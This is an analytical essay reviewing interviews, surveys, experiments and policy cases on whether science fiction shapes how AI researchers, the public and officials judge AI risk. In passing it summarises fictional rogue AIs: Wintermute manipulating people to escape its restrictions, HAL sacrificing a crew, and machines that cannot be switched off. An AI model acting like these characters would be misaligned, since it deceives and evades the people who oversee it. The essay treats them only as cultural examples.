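Somebody who has read a lot of stories may find an argument easier to accept, even when the argument doesn't depend on a story. Instrumental convergence might seem obvious to a researcher who grew up with HAL and far-fetched to one who didn't, and readers couldn't see that difference in their published papers. Few people have tried the simplest way to find out, which is to ask researchers what they read and watch. In *AI & SF?*, a message to an online discussion group for humanities scholars, McCarty (2022) was still asking for good studies of how AI and science fiction are related. He knew of one that had involved interviewing AI researchers.

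### Twenty researchers in the United Kingdom

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers based in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading, and combined the answers with existing evidence. They found six ways in which literature plays a part in AI research. Dillon gave examples of each in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022).

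| Role of literature | Example |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a cooler interface |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories helped to make one researcher want to be an expert in cognitive robotics, a real-life version of his heroine Susan Calvin |
| Community formation | A researcher whose centre had named rooms after Asimov and Banks felt she ought to read them |
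| Science communication | Researchers use well-known films as examples, or explain why their work is nothing like them |
| Ethical thinking | One researcher said that Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had helped to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness |
| Modelling of social futures | Researchers discussed Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy as pictures of where their work might lead |

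*Neuromancer* (1984) is a rogue-AI story in which an AI called Wintermute manipulates a group of criminals into freeing it from its legal restrictions. This researcher remembered the book for its interface, though a reader could easily have come away worried about machines that escape control, and added that it hadn't given the team its research ideas. Even when we know that an expert has read a story about rogue AI, we therefore know little about what they took from it.

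Dillon thinks claims of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be wrong or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people commonly say he invented it in a story. In one of her better examples, Clarke's fiction about a space elevator inspired Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying, without success, to design a pulley that could haul things into space.

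None of the researchers in Dillon's account says that a story made AI seem more or less dangerous. They come closest when discussing familiar stories, from *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* to *Star Wars* and *Robot & Frank*, a gentle film about an old burglar and his robot carer. Many interviewees said that such stories sometimes influence them, and that they have to know the stories to explain their work to the public. This influence could affect how dangerous they think AI is, or only how they talk about it in lectures.

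The finding about careers may matter for AI risk because fiction could influence expert opinion by affecting who becomes an expert. If people who love stories about helpful robots are more likely to become roboticists, and were already more optimistic about robots than most people, then roboticists would be more optimistic than the public partly because of fiction, even if no roboticist ever changed their mind because of a book. Frightening stories could have the same effect on safety research by attracting people who were already worried. An interviewer who asks only whether a story changed someone's opinion would miss this effect.

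Interviews with twenty people can show that an experience occurs but not how common it is. If twenty randomly chosen researchers were asked whether a story had ever changed their estimate of the danger from AI, and all of them said no, the true share with that experience could still be as high as 14%. At that share, a random sample of twenty would include none of them about one time in 20. The uncertainty is greater with volunteers, because people who enjoy talking about novels are probably more willing to be interviewed about them.

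The researchers also all worked in Britain. Researchers who grew up with Astro Boy in Japan might well give different answers. Dillon published her account in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, so British researchers might also answer differently today. She says that the most influential works in the interviews may have been mainly by white Anglo-American men, and she worries that a shared taste for them could put some people off the field.

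### When a danger sounds like a film

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews conducted in summer 2020 with 25 scholars from many fields, including literature and education. Only some of them built AI systems. The interviewers asked about common public stories, not the scholars' own reading. One scientist volunteered that stories of AI as a threat to jobs or to human existence are "very annoying if you work in the field". Another thought that human-level AI was a question for science fiction, and almost all the scholars said something similar about superintelligence.

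Their answers suggest that films could make experts less worried. A researcher who has spent years telling people that AI is nothing like *The Terminator* might dismiss a new warning as more of the same. But the annoyed scientist also had a technical reason, saying that AI systems could beat people only at narrow, well-defined tasks. That was a fair description of most systems in 2020, and someone who had never seen a film about robots could have reached the same conclusion. It is much less accurate now, so repeating the interviews would be a good test. If these scholars were unworried because of the technical limits, they should have become more worried as the systems improved.

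Expertise can also change how people see a film. One of the scientists described HAL's decision in *2001* to put the mission above the lives of the crew as "an error of specification from a software standpoint". Most viewers probably wouldn't think of it that way, so the scientist seems to have brought that idea to the film. So if a survey found that safety researchers were unusually fond of *2001*, it might only mean that their work had given them a reason to like it.

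A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), offers an explanation for experts' disagreements that doesn't involve fiction. It asked 111 AI experts about safety concepts and arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for worrying, though others may have known the argument without knowing its name. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. It would be useful to know whether the experts who hadn't heard of instrumental convergence got their idea of the danger from films instead.

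The same survey discusses an earlier project in which Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about their views on risk. Machine-learning researchers preferred reading material that was technical rather than philosophical and written by other machine-learning researchers. This is a good reason not to use a novel to persuade them, but it doesn't show that novels have no effect on them, because people don't usually read novels to be persuaded.

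### Herbert Simon's books

Archives offer a way to check what researchers remember. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who won a Nobel prize for his work on how people make decisions, wrote the early program Logic Theorist with Allen Newell. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) compiled an archive of about 37,000 documents from Simon's papers and compared his writing with about 450 books from his library. Wiscomb combined computer searches of the documents with close reading, and concluded that literature had profoundly influenced Simon's scientific work. In one chapter, Wiscomb interprets Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior*, in light of the Greek and Roman tragedies he loved and translated. In another, Wiscomb argues that Simon carried the book's idea of a human decision-maker over into Logic Theorist.

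The archive shows that Simon read widely and seriously. It is harder to show that he would have done different science without the tragedies, since he was also reading economics, psychology and political science. His fascination with mazes is the best test because it can be dated. In 1956, Simon published a paper on rational choice that described life as a search through a large branching maze. The paper's ideas led him to write his only short story, "The Apple", about a man named Hugo who wanders through a castle and can never go back to a room he has left. Simon first read Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", about a seemingly endless library, in late 1960 or early 1961, when a colleague brought him a copy of Borges's stories. The historian Pamela McCorduck, a friend of Simon's, gives this sequence in her memoir chapter *Herbert Simon*.

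Borges therefore can't have given Simon the idea of life as a maze. Simon recognized his own idea in Borges, and was so pleased that he wrote to ask for a meeting, the only time he ever did this with a celebrity. They met in Buenos Aires in December 1970. Simon wanted to know what theory lay behind the mazes, and Borges told him that the stories had simply grown as stories. Without the dates, anyone comparing Simon's work with Borges's might easily have concluded that the novelist influenced the scientist. (Borges in fact never wrote a novel, but the same mistake would be easy to make with any writer.)

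Simon's account of the meeting shows why dates need checking. His memoir gives the date as December 1970 in one chapter and December 1969 in the acknowledgments, as Crespo (2023) found while preparing a fuller English version of the conversation. Simon also confuses the society that had invited him with another. These are small errors, but he made them even though he had been eager for the meeting and had letters to consult. A researcher telling an interviewer which book mattered to them at twelve usually has no such records and is not recalling something they had looked forward to.

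Simon's reading doesn't seem to have made him afraid of machines. In the 1970s he liked to ask people to vote on whether humans should let computers replace them if the computers shared human values, were less prone to human frailty and could carry those values on better than people could. The question had once nearly got him thrown out of a dinner party at Yale. McCorduck didn't reject the idea outright, which astonished him, though she later pointed out that such machines might have values of their own. That possibility, which Simon's proposal ruled out by assumption, is close to what researchers now call misalignment. His case shows that a founder of AI could know the classics very well and still treat human replacement as a topic for debate, though one case can't show that literature has no effect on views of danger.

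### The favourite books of people who run AI companies

The best-known claims about fiction and AI concern technology leaders. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, nearly every technology billionaire has a science-fiction novel that they read as a teenager. Bill Gates's was *Stranger in a Strange Land*, about a Martian visitor to Earth, and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin's was *Snow Crash*, about hackers and a computer virus. For Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, it was Banks's Culture series. Bezos may well love the books, but he can't have read them as a teenager, because the first one came out in 1987, when he was 23.

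The Culture novels are almost the opposite of *The Terminator*. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run a rich, peaceful civilization whose human citizens live more or less as they please. The Minds can be devious, especially towards other civilizations, but they are fond of their people. A reader who took the books as a forecast would expect superintelligence to go well. People who complain about killer robots in films tend to forget that if fiction does affect the people who build AI, it could make them too confident as well as too frightened.

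Elon Musk's case shows how hard it is to infer someone's opinion from a favourite book. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, described himself on Twitter in 2018 as a utopian anarchist of the kind Iain Banks wrote about. He also named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after spaceships in Banks's Culture novels. He announced the first of those names in January 2015, the same month he promised $10 million for AI safety research. The names show only that he finds a future like the Culture attractive, and he could believe that such a society is possible but that people are likely to get something much worse.

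In May 2024, on the day OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, the company's head, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". He was referring to Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with the voice of his computer's operating system. The system eventually leaves him, as do all the others like it. The post was good publicity and suggests that Altman saw a resemblance between the film and the product. It doesn't show whether the film gave anyone at OpenAI the idea, and people had been trying to build talking computers for decades.

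Public remarks like these are weaker evidence than research interviews, because company heads want to impress customers, investors and future employees. Citing a novel about a benevolent AI makes a company's goal sound attractive, while a leader who was frightened by *Colossus* would have good reason not to mention it.

### The study that is missing

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI researchers both how dangerous they think AI is and what part fiction played in their answer. Such a survey would need to collect the estimates of danger before mentioning any book or film, since a question about *The Terminator* might affect later answers. Respondents could then explain what first made them more or less worried, without being prompted about fiction. Only after that should they see a list of works, featuring both friendly and murderous machines, and say which ones they know and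 when they first encountered them. The survey should include both safety researchers and other AI researchers so that their answers can be compared.

Even a very good survey couldn't separate cause from effect. An experiment could, by randomly assigning researchers to watch either a film about rogue AI or an unrelated film, then asking for their estimates of AI risk again some months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.14 standard deviations in Oschatz and Marker's review, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the experiment would need about 800 researchers in each group. Recruiting that many would be difficult, although more than 4,000 researchers answered University College London's survey.

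Following students would be slower but probably more informative, because most researchers encountered these stories long before they became experts. Interviewers could ask new doctoral students what they have read, what they fear and why they chose AI, then interview them again every few years. They could also follow students who considered AI but chose another subject, to see whether fiction affects who enters the field.

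## Surveys and experiments with audiences

Social scientists have asked thousands of ordinary viewers what they watch and what they think of AI. They have also shown volunteers films, clips and pictures and measured whether their opinions changed. Nobody has yet done the same with AI researchers. Most of these studies date from before ChatGPT, when few respondents had ever talked to an AI system, so their percentages are out of date. The studies are still useful for testing whether fiction and opinion are connected at all.

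### What people fear, and what comes to mind first

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had drawn from 300 works. Two of the hopes, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. The other two, AI that fulfils one's desires and AI that gives power over others, did not, and neither did any of the fears.

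However, the respondents were reacting to ideas that had just been described to them. They might not have thought of an AI uprising on their own, and someone who has never seen a film about robots could easily dislike the idea of AI that gives its owners power over others.

An open-ended question is a better way to find out what is already on people's minds. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reported a March 2020 survey in which 1,936 American adults were asked for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups, and an answer could belong to more than one.

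| First thing that came to mind | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Technology in general, such as robots or computers | 48% |
| Dangers, such as machines taking over, surveillance or job losses | 13% |
| Science fiction | 11% |
| Particular products and uses, such as Alexa or self-driving cars | 9% |
| Benefits, such as a better future | 9% |

Only 35 people, fewer than 2% of the sample, mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. Another 15 mentioned *I, Robot* and ten mentioned HAL or *2001*. Many students in the Budapest interviews did think of *The Terminator* first, but they were imagining a bad future. People may think of the film when asked about an AI disaster but not when they just hear "AI".

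The survey could still understate how much people's ideas about AI come from films. The most common answer, given by 554 people, was robots, and we can't tell whether they were picturing a Terminator, a factory arm or a vacuum cleaner. But the people who named science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than everyone else, after Brewer and colleagues controlled for other differences between them.

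### Viewing habits and opinions of AI

Brewer and colleagues also asked how often people watched science fiction, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. After they allowed for education, income, politics, religion and several other things, people who watched a lot of science fiction supported AI about as much as people who watched little. People who followed technology news were more supportive.

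Even a strong link between viewing and fear would not have shown that films make people afraid, because fearful people may choose frightening films. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people are afraid of AI before they have seen any film about it. If 60% of the fearful people see a film about killer robots, but only 40% of the others do, the audience will consist of 300 fearful people and 200 others. In a survey, 60% of viewers would then say they were afraid of AI, compared with 40% of non-viewers, even though the film had changed nobody's mind. Age, sex or an interest in computers could produce the same pattern by affecting both what people watch and what they think of AI.

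A survey could also find no link between watching science fiction and fearing AI even if the films make viewers slightly more afraid. This could happen if the people who watch the most science fiction are those who love technology, and their enthusiasm offsets the added fear.

Interviewing the same people twice solves part of the problem, because an opinion formed later can't have caused earlier viewing. Brewer and colleagues went back to 1,205 of their respondents about six months later. People who had been watching science fiction nearly every day had become 0.06 points more supportive of AI than people who rarely watched it, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The true difference probably lies between 0.12 points less supportive and 0.24 points more. Regular viewers are therefore unlikely to have become much more fearful of AI, at least over those six months.

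However, six months in adulthood may be the wrong period to study. If someone saw *Terminator 2* at 15, any lasting reaction to it would already have been part of the opinion they gave in the first interview. The question about viewing also did not distinguish between watching *Star Trek* and watching *The Terminator*.

Brewer and colleagues did find a connection between watching science fiction and support for AI when they took people's other habits into account. Watching more science fiction went with more support among people who also followed technology news, and with less support among people who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. By their estimates, each step up the four-step viewing scale goes with a rise in support of about 0.20 points for someone who follows technology news nearly every day but rarely talks about technology, and a fall of about 0.25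 points for someone with the reverse habits.

News coverage of AI was mostly positive in 2020, so it may have encouraged people to see the helpful machines in fiction as the realistic ones. Conversations may have made the frightening machines seem realistic instead. This is a plausible account of how fiction could affect people differently, but the evidence for it is slight, because adding the combinations to the analysis raised the share of variation in opinion it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

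Other surveys have found clearer links. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, held focus groups and surveyed Americans online, receiving 1,222 responses. In the survey, people's beliefs about AI in entertainment correlated with their beliefs about AI in reality. Causation is particularly hard to establish here, because a film might persuade someone that AI can have feelings, but someone who already thinks so will also find a film about an AI with feelings more realistic.

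A February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans covered two speculative technologies: copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable. On a five-point scale, people who watched science fiction nearly every day supported copying minds about 0.9 points more than people who rarely watched it, and changing planets about 0.5 points more. The television series *Black Mirror* has shown copied minds working as imprisoned servants and suffering repeated electrocution, but stories like these evidently haven't put regular viewers off. People who watch grim stories about a technology don't reliably take a negative view of it, perhaps because people who like new technology also like science fiction, however grim it is.

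### How far experts and the public differ

In most respects, AI experts are much less worried about AI than the public is. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 51% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. If the experts had watched plenty of frightening films about AI, this gap may be evidence that such films don't strongly affect everyone.

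This gap is very large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. Experts know more about how the systems work, many earn their living from AI, and people who dislike a technology seldom make a career of it. The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to AI. In the 2020 survey, support for AI was lower among women and among people with less education or lower incomes, regardless of how much science fiction they watched. A profession made up largely of well-paid male graduates would therefore probably be more positive about AI than the public, even without any special knowledge.

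We also can't learn much about researchers' views on extinction from survey questions about daily life, because a researcher can be delighted with AI as a tool and still think there is a serious chance that a later system will escape human control.

### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

Experiments avoid the problem of fearful people choosing frightening films, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) separately reports an experiment that was part of the March 2020 survey. The experiment is one of the few to use *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, although it used only a picture.

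All 1,936 people first read a short definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. The researchers also showed people either no picture, pictures representing Alexa and Siri, pictures of two friendly-looking real robots, or pictures of the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron.

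The film pictures made no clear difference by themselves. With roughly 500 people in each picture group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of about 0.16 points on the scale from 0 to 4, so any general effect is probably smaller than that. The sentences had slightly more effect, with average support of 2.59 among people who read the promise, 2.50 among those who read no sentence, and 2.41 among those who read the warning. Neither the promise nor the warning group differed clearly from the group that read no sentence.

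Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw Skynet, the Terminator and Ultron. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the promise and saw Alexa and Siri. The gap of nearly half a point overstates the effect of the pictures, since the two groups also read opposite sentences. With 16 groups of about 120 people each, the highest and lowest would also differ by about 0.3 points on average even if neither the words nor the pictures had any effect.

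There is some reason to take the pattern seriously, because the groups with the most extreme results were the two whose words and pictures matched best, and some earlier research on climate change had found that pictures can reinforce a matching message. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who didn't know much about AI needed the sentence to understand what the picture meant. If the result holds up, the Terminator pictures that newspapers print beside articles on AI safety make a warning somewhat more effective but don't create fear by themselves.

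A brief look at a picture of Ultron is also much less exposure than watching *Age of Ultron*. The picture has no plot for people to become absorbed in, and participants gave their opinions immediately after seeing it. The experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films they may have already seen. Anyone who had never heard of Ultron saw only a sinister metal face.

### The label "killer robots"

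Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". Critics have accused the campaigners of using the language of films to frighten the public. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described in her openDemocracy article *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*. Half read a question about the weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". She then asked about the campaign for a ban, calling its target "autonomous weapons" for half the sample and "killer robots" for the rest.

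Overall, 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign, and the wording made almost no difference to either answer. With 500 people reading each version, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect of the label. The label might also frighten some people and make the subject seem silly to others, and these reactions could offset each other. Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way.

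She concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary, not because of the name. The result supports only the narrower claim that the name adds little once somebody has described a machine that decides whom to kill. It doesn't show where the fear came from. People who grew up with *The Terminator* may picture it just as readily when they read "autonomous weapons", so both halves of the sample may have had the film in mind.

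The most common reason people gave for opposing autonomous weapons was that machines can't match human judgement in complicated situations. Others mentioned accountability, empathy and the possibility of error. Campaigners and military lawyers make the same arguments. One respondent who was unsure did mention "the terminator in real life". Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, who presumably know more about war than most people.

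Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested the films' influence more directly, in research published in 2018. On the political science site Good Authority, they described it as a response to Ed Finn, who had written in The New York Times that stories of killer robots were a dangerous way to think about AI. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so they had films in mind when they gave their opinions. The other half answered it afterwards.

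Reminding people of the films did not significantly change opposition to the weapons across the whole sample, and neither did using the words "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and the reminder made the most devoted fans even more opposed.

Fans choose which films they watch, so the link between viewing and opposition may not show that the films cause opposition. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because fans were assigned at random to receive it. It suggests that having seen many films can affect someone's judgement when something brings those films to mind. But the finding depends on a small part of the sample. If a tenth of the 1,000 people were devoted fans, about 50 of them would have received the reminder and 50 would not, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in opposition between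 the two groups. Another team should repeat the test with many more fans before anyone relies on the result.

### A whole film about a helpful robot

Very few researchers have shown people an entire film. Appel, Krause and colleagues did so for *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, about a burglar and his robot carer, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about journalists and a man who claims to have built a time machine. Straight after the film, and again about two weeks later, the students answered questions about robots that care for old people.

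Those who had watched *Robot & Frank* felt they had a much clearer idea of what robots that help old people were. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.97 points two weeks later. Some of this difference is to be expected, because one of the statements they rated was that they could name several chores a robot could do for old people, and the film shows a robot doing such chores.

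The film did not clearly make people more willing to use a care robot. They were 0.16 points more willing on average, but with so few students the true effect could easily be half a point in either direction. Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave people a clearer idea of the robots, people with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted better with their own principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use one. However, only the choice of film was random. Students who already liked the idea of care robots may have felt more comfortable with them and been more willing to use them for that reason, regardless of the film.

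The experiment is still useful evidence against the assumption that science fiction about robots must make people afraid. In an earlier experiment that Appel and colleagues describe, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than those who read a leaflet about it. *Robot & Frank* is an unusually gentle film, though, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have made people more negative. If *Colossus* gave viewers an equally clear and lasting picture of an AI system, that system was one nobody could switch off.

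They also discuss research suggesting that readers use information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they use information from stories with ordinary settings. The kidnapping story that affected Appel and Richter's readers had an ordinary setting, so its effect may be larger than the effect a film about robots from the future would have on people's beliefs.

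### Stories that change what people think is justified

The strongest experimental evidence that dark fiction can affect opinions comes from research on dystopian stories rather than stories about AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories, in which cruel rulers oppress people until somebody rebels. The participants were 272 adults recruited online and about 700 students. Some read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, a novel about a government that makes teenagers fight to the death on television, and then watched scenes from the film. Others read and watched nothing.

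Everyone then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government would be, using a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table gives the average ratings across the three experiments.

| Action against an unjust government | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
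| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story made people somewhat more tolerant of violence, but most were still far from approving of it. Ratings on the slider rose by an average of seven points, which doesn't mean that another 7% of people had come to support armed rebellion.

Jones and Paris also tested whether violent scenes alone would have the same effect. In one experiment, students who watched violent clips from the *Fast and Furious* films, which aren't about politics, became no more willing to justify violence. In another, real news reports of protests in Thailand had little effect on students, and those who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest seven points higher than those who had seen the news. Writing for Good Authority, Jones and Paris argued that the story itself, not just the violence in it, had made the difference.

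The comparison with the news is weaker than it first appears. According to the online appendix by Jones and Paris, *The Hunger Games* raised the ratings for violent protest and armed rebellion in that experiment by only five points compared with no story, and neither rise was statistically significant. They also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. The evidence is stronger when they combine all three experiments.

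The stories changed participants' views of what people may do to a bad government but showed no sign of reducing trust in politicians, which many critics expect dark fiction to do. The average trust score was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it.

Films about rogue AI could have a similar effect. A film in which heroes blow up a company's laboratory to stop Skynet might make viewers more willing to accept drastic action against a dangerous AI system without making them think such a system is more likely. Nobody has tested this, and an experimenter who asked only about the probability of disaster would miss this effect.

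### Whether experts would react in the same way

None of these experiments recruited AI experts. Appel and colleagues write that science fiction could affect technology through the scientists who invent it or the public who accept or reject it, but they studied only the public. They mention case studies and many anecdotes about science fiction's influence on scientists.

Experts might react less strongly than these volunteers did. Bingaman and colleagues thought their pictures might have needed an explanatory sentence because people knew so little about AI, but a researcher who works with AI every day doesn't need to learn from *Robot & Frank* what a robot can do. Experts might also react more strongly. In Young and Carpenter's survey, a reminder of films affected only devoted science fiction fans, and the interviews with British researchers suggest that many people in AI are such fans. If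 that finding holds up, results for the average filmgoer may be a poor guide to how AI researchers react.

The experiments also measured opinions and intentions, but did not track what people did afterward. A small change on a five-point scale matters little if a member of the public soon forgets it. It would matter more if it affected which problem a researcher chose to work on or whether a company released a system, but experts make such decisions slowly, and a film would be only one influence alongside colleagues, budgets and test results.

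Anyone who already surveys AI researchers could test them the way Bingaman and colleagues tested the public, by showing half of them a picture of Skynet or Ultron before asking about risk. This would add a few seconds to the questionnaire. It would show only whether a reminder of a film can affect an expert's stated opinion for a few minutes.

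## Cases in which film entered AI policy

If films make people afraid of AI, they could do the most harm through the law. People who regard AI as an existential threat have proposed an industry pause, a moratorium imposed by law, and a federal agency to license advanced systems. One legal argument is that officials should allow for the distorting influence of science fiction before they decide on any such policy. For decades, computers, robots and androids in films and television series have rebelled or malfunctioned and killed people, and social science research is cited to support the claim that these stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively. A pause or moratorium could be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and licensing could stifle innovation.

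In four cases, officials or campaigners are on record discussing a film or novel while dealing with computers or AI. Few of them were experts. The story might have changed what they decided, when they decided it, or only how they explained it.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. He thinks he has found a game and starts a simulated war. The computer can't tell the game from reality and tries to launch the missiles, until it learns that nobody can win.

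Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and members of Congress, he asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) wrote that Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies by several agencies. This work ended in September 1984, when Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

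Kaplan reconstructed the link between the question and the directive more than 30 years after the events. The link is believable because the dates fit and officials usually answer a president's questions. It is less clear whether they would have produced a similar directive anyway. Vessey needed only a week to answer, so somebody in the armed forces probably already knew about the weakness. Reagan's interest may therefore have sped up the decision without changing it. Still, of the four cases, this one has the best evidence that a film affected policy. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* greatly overstates the film's influence when it thanks Broderick for the lack of accidental nuclear wars.

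The directive that *WarGames* influenced was about computer security and had little to do with rogue AI. Kaplan took Reagan to be asking whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. There is no sign that the directive drew on the film's more frightening idea, that a computer in charge of nuclear weapons might misunderstand what it is doing. Reagan also did what defenders of science fiction recommend when he took a possibility from a story and asked someone who could find out whether it was real.

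### Campaigners and the Terminator

Researchers have studied the campaign against autonomous weapons more closely than any other case. Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She described much of the history earlier in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), and has also surveyed Americans about these weapons.

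Journalists were comparing autonomous weapons with the Terminator as early as 2007, before any campaign against these weapons existed. In 2008 the roboticist Noel Sharkey told reporters that the laws of war require soldiers to tell combatants from other people, and that he saw no way autonomous robots could do this. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers that he co-founded, raised the issue in 2009. Established disarmament organizations turned down the committee's request for help because they worried that people would see the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood-style fears. A coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013.

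Films therefore seem to have delayed the campaign, which is the opposite of what the legal argument implies. Carpenter's explanation deserves some weight because she had spoken to campaigners directly. However, an organization that once passed over a cause might rather blame the hype around it than admit it wasn't interested.

The campaigners then chose the name "killer robots", partly because they couldn't escape the comparison with science fiction. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, likened this to a *Game of Thrones* character's advice to turn an insult into armour. He thought campaigners should mention science fiction early and then move on to the real world. The campaigners wrote about killer robots in press releases, but discussed "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" with governments and military lawyers. Their mascot was a friendly robot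 called David Wreckham. Carpenter thought the name affected press coverage, although it made almost no difference to the people she surveyed.

In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a picture from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned either film in the formal debate. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, an invited expert, began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and said he would take an "objective" view. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defended the weapons, accused the campaign of "hype". Carpenter concluded that the speakers who brought up science fiction were trying to discredit the campaign.

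Carpenter is sympathetic to the campaigners, and they didn't avoid films as consistently as her account suggests. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told her that "we're not talking about the Terminator". But Carpenter cites two articles Wareham wrote in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter points out that newspaper editors usually choose the headlines for opinion pieces. That can't explain these two headlines, because the articles appeared on the websites of the campaign and of Human Rights Watch, the organization leading it.

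References to films can do more than frighten people or make opponents look foolish. Carpenter suggested in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that jokes about science fiction can make an ugly argument less hostile and help people who disagree feel that they belong to the same group. The films affected when the campaign began and how people talked about it, but there is little sign that they affected its demands. Its main arguments came from the laws of war, and Sharkey had made one of them to reporters five years before the launch.

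### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Before Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, he spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, according to the Associated Press. The film came out that July, and its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) described the viewing in its account of how Biden reached the order. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with him and said that if Biden hadn't been concerned about AI before, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

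Boak and O'Brien didn't say which weekend it was, but they described much other activity on AI. In June, before the film opened, Biden told campaigners at a meeting in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. His science advisers focused on AI at two meetings, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard about software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien wrote that the risk of fake images and sounds led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated content, and they didn't trace any part of the order to the film.

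President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. The order built on voluntary commitments that companies had already made, so this requirement was not necessarily a response to the Entity, the rogue AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*.

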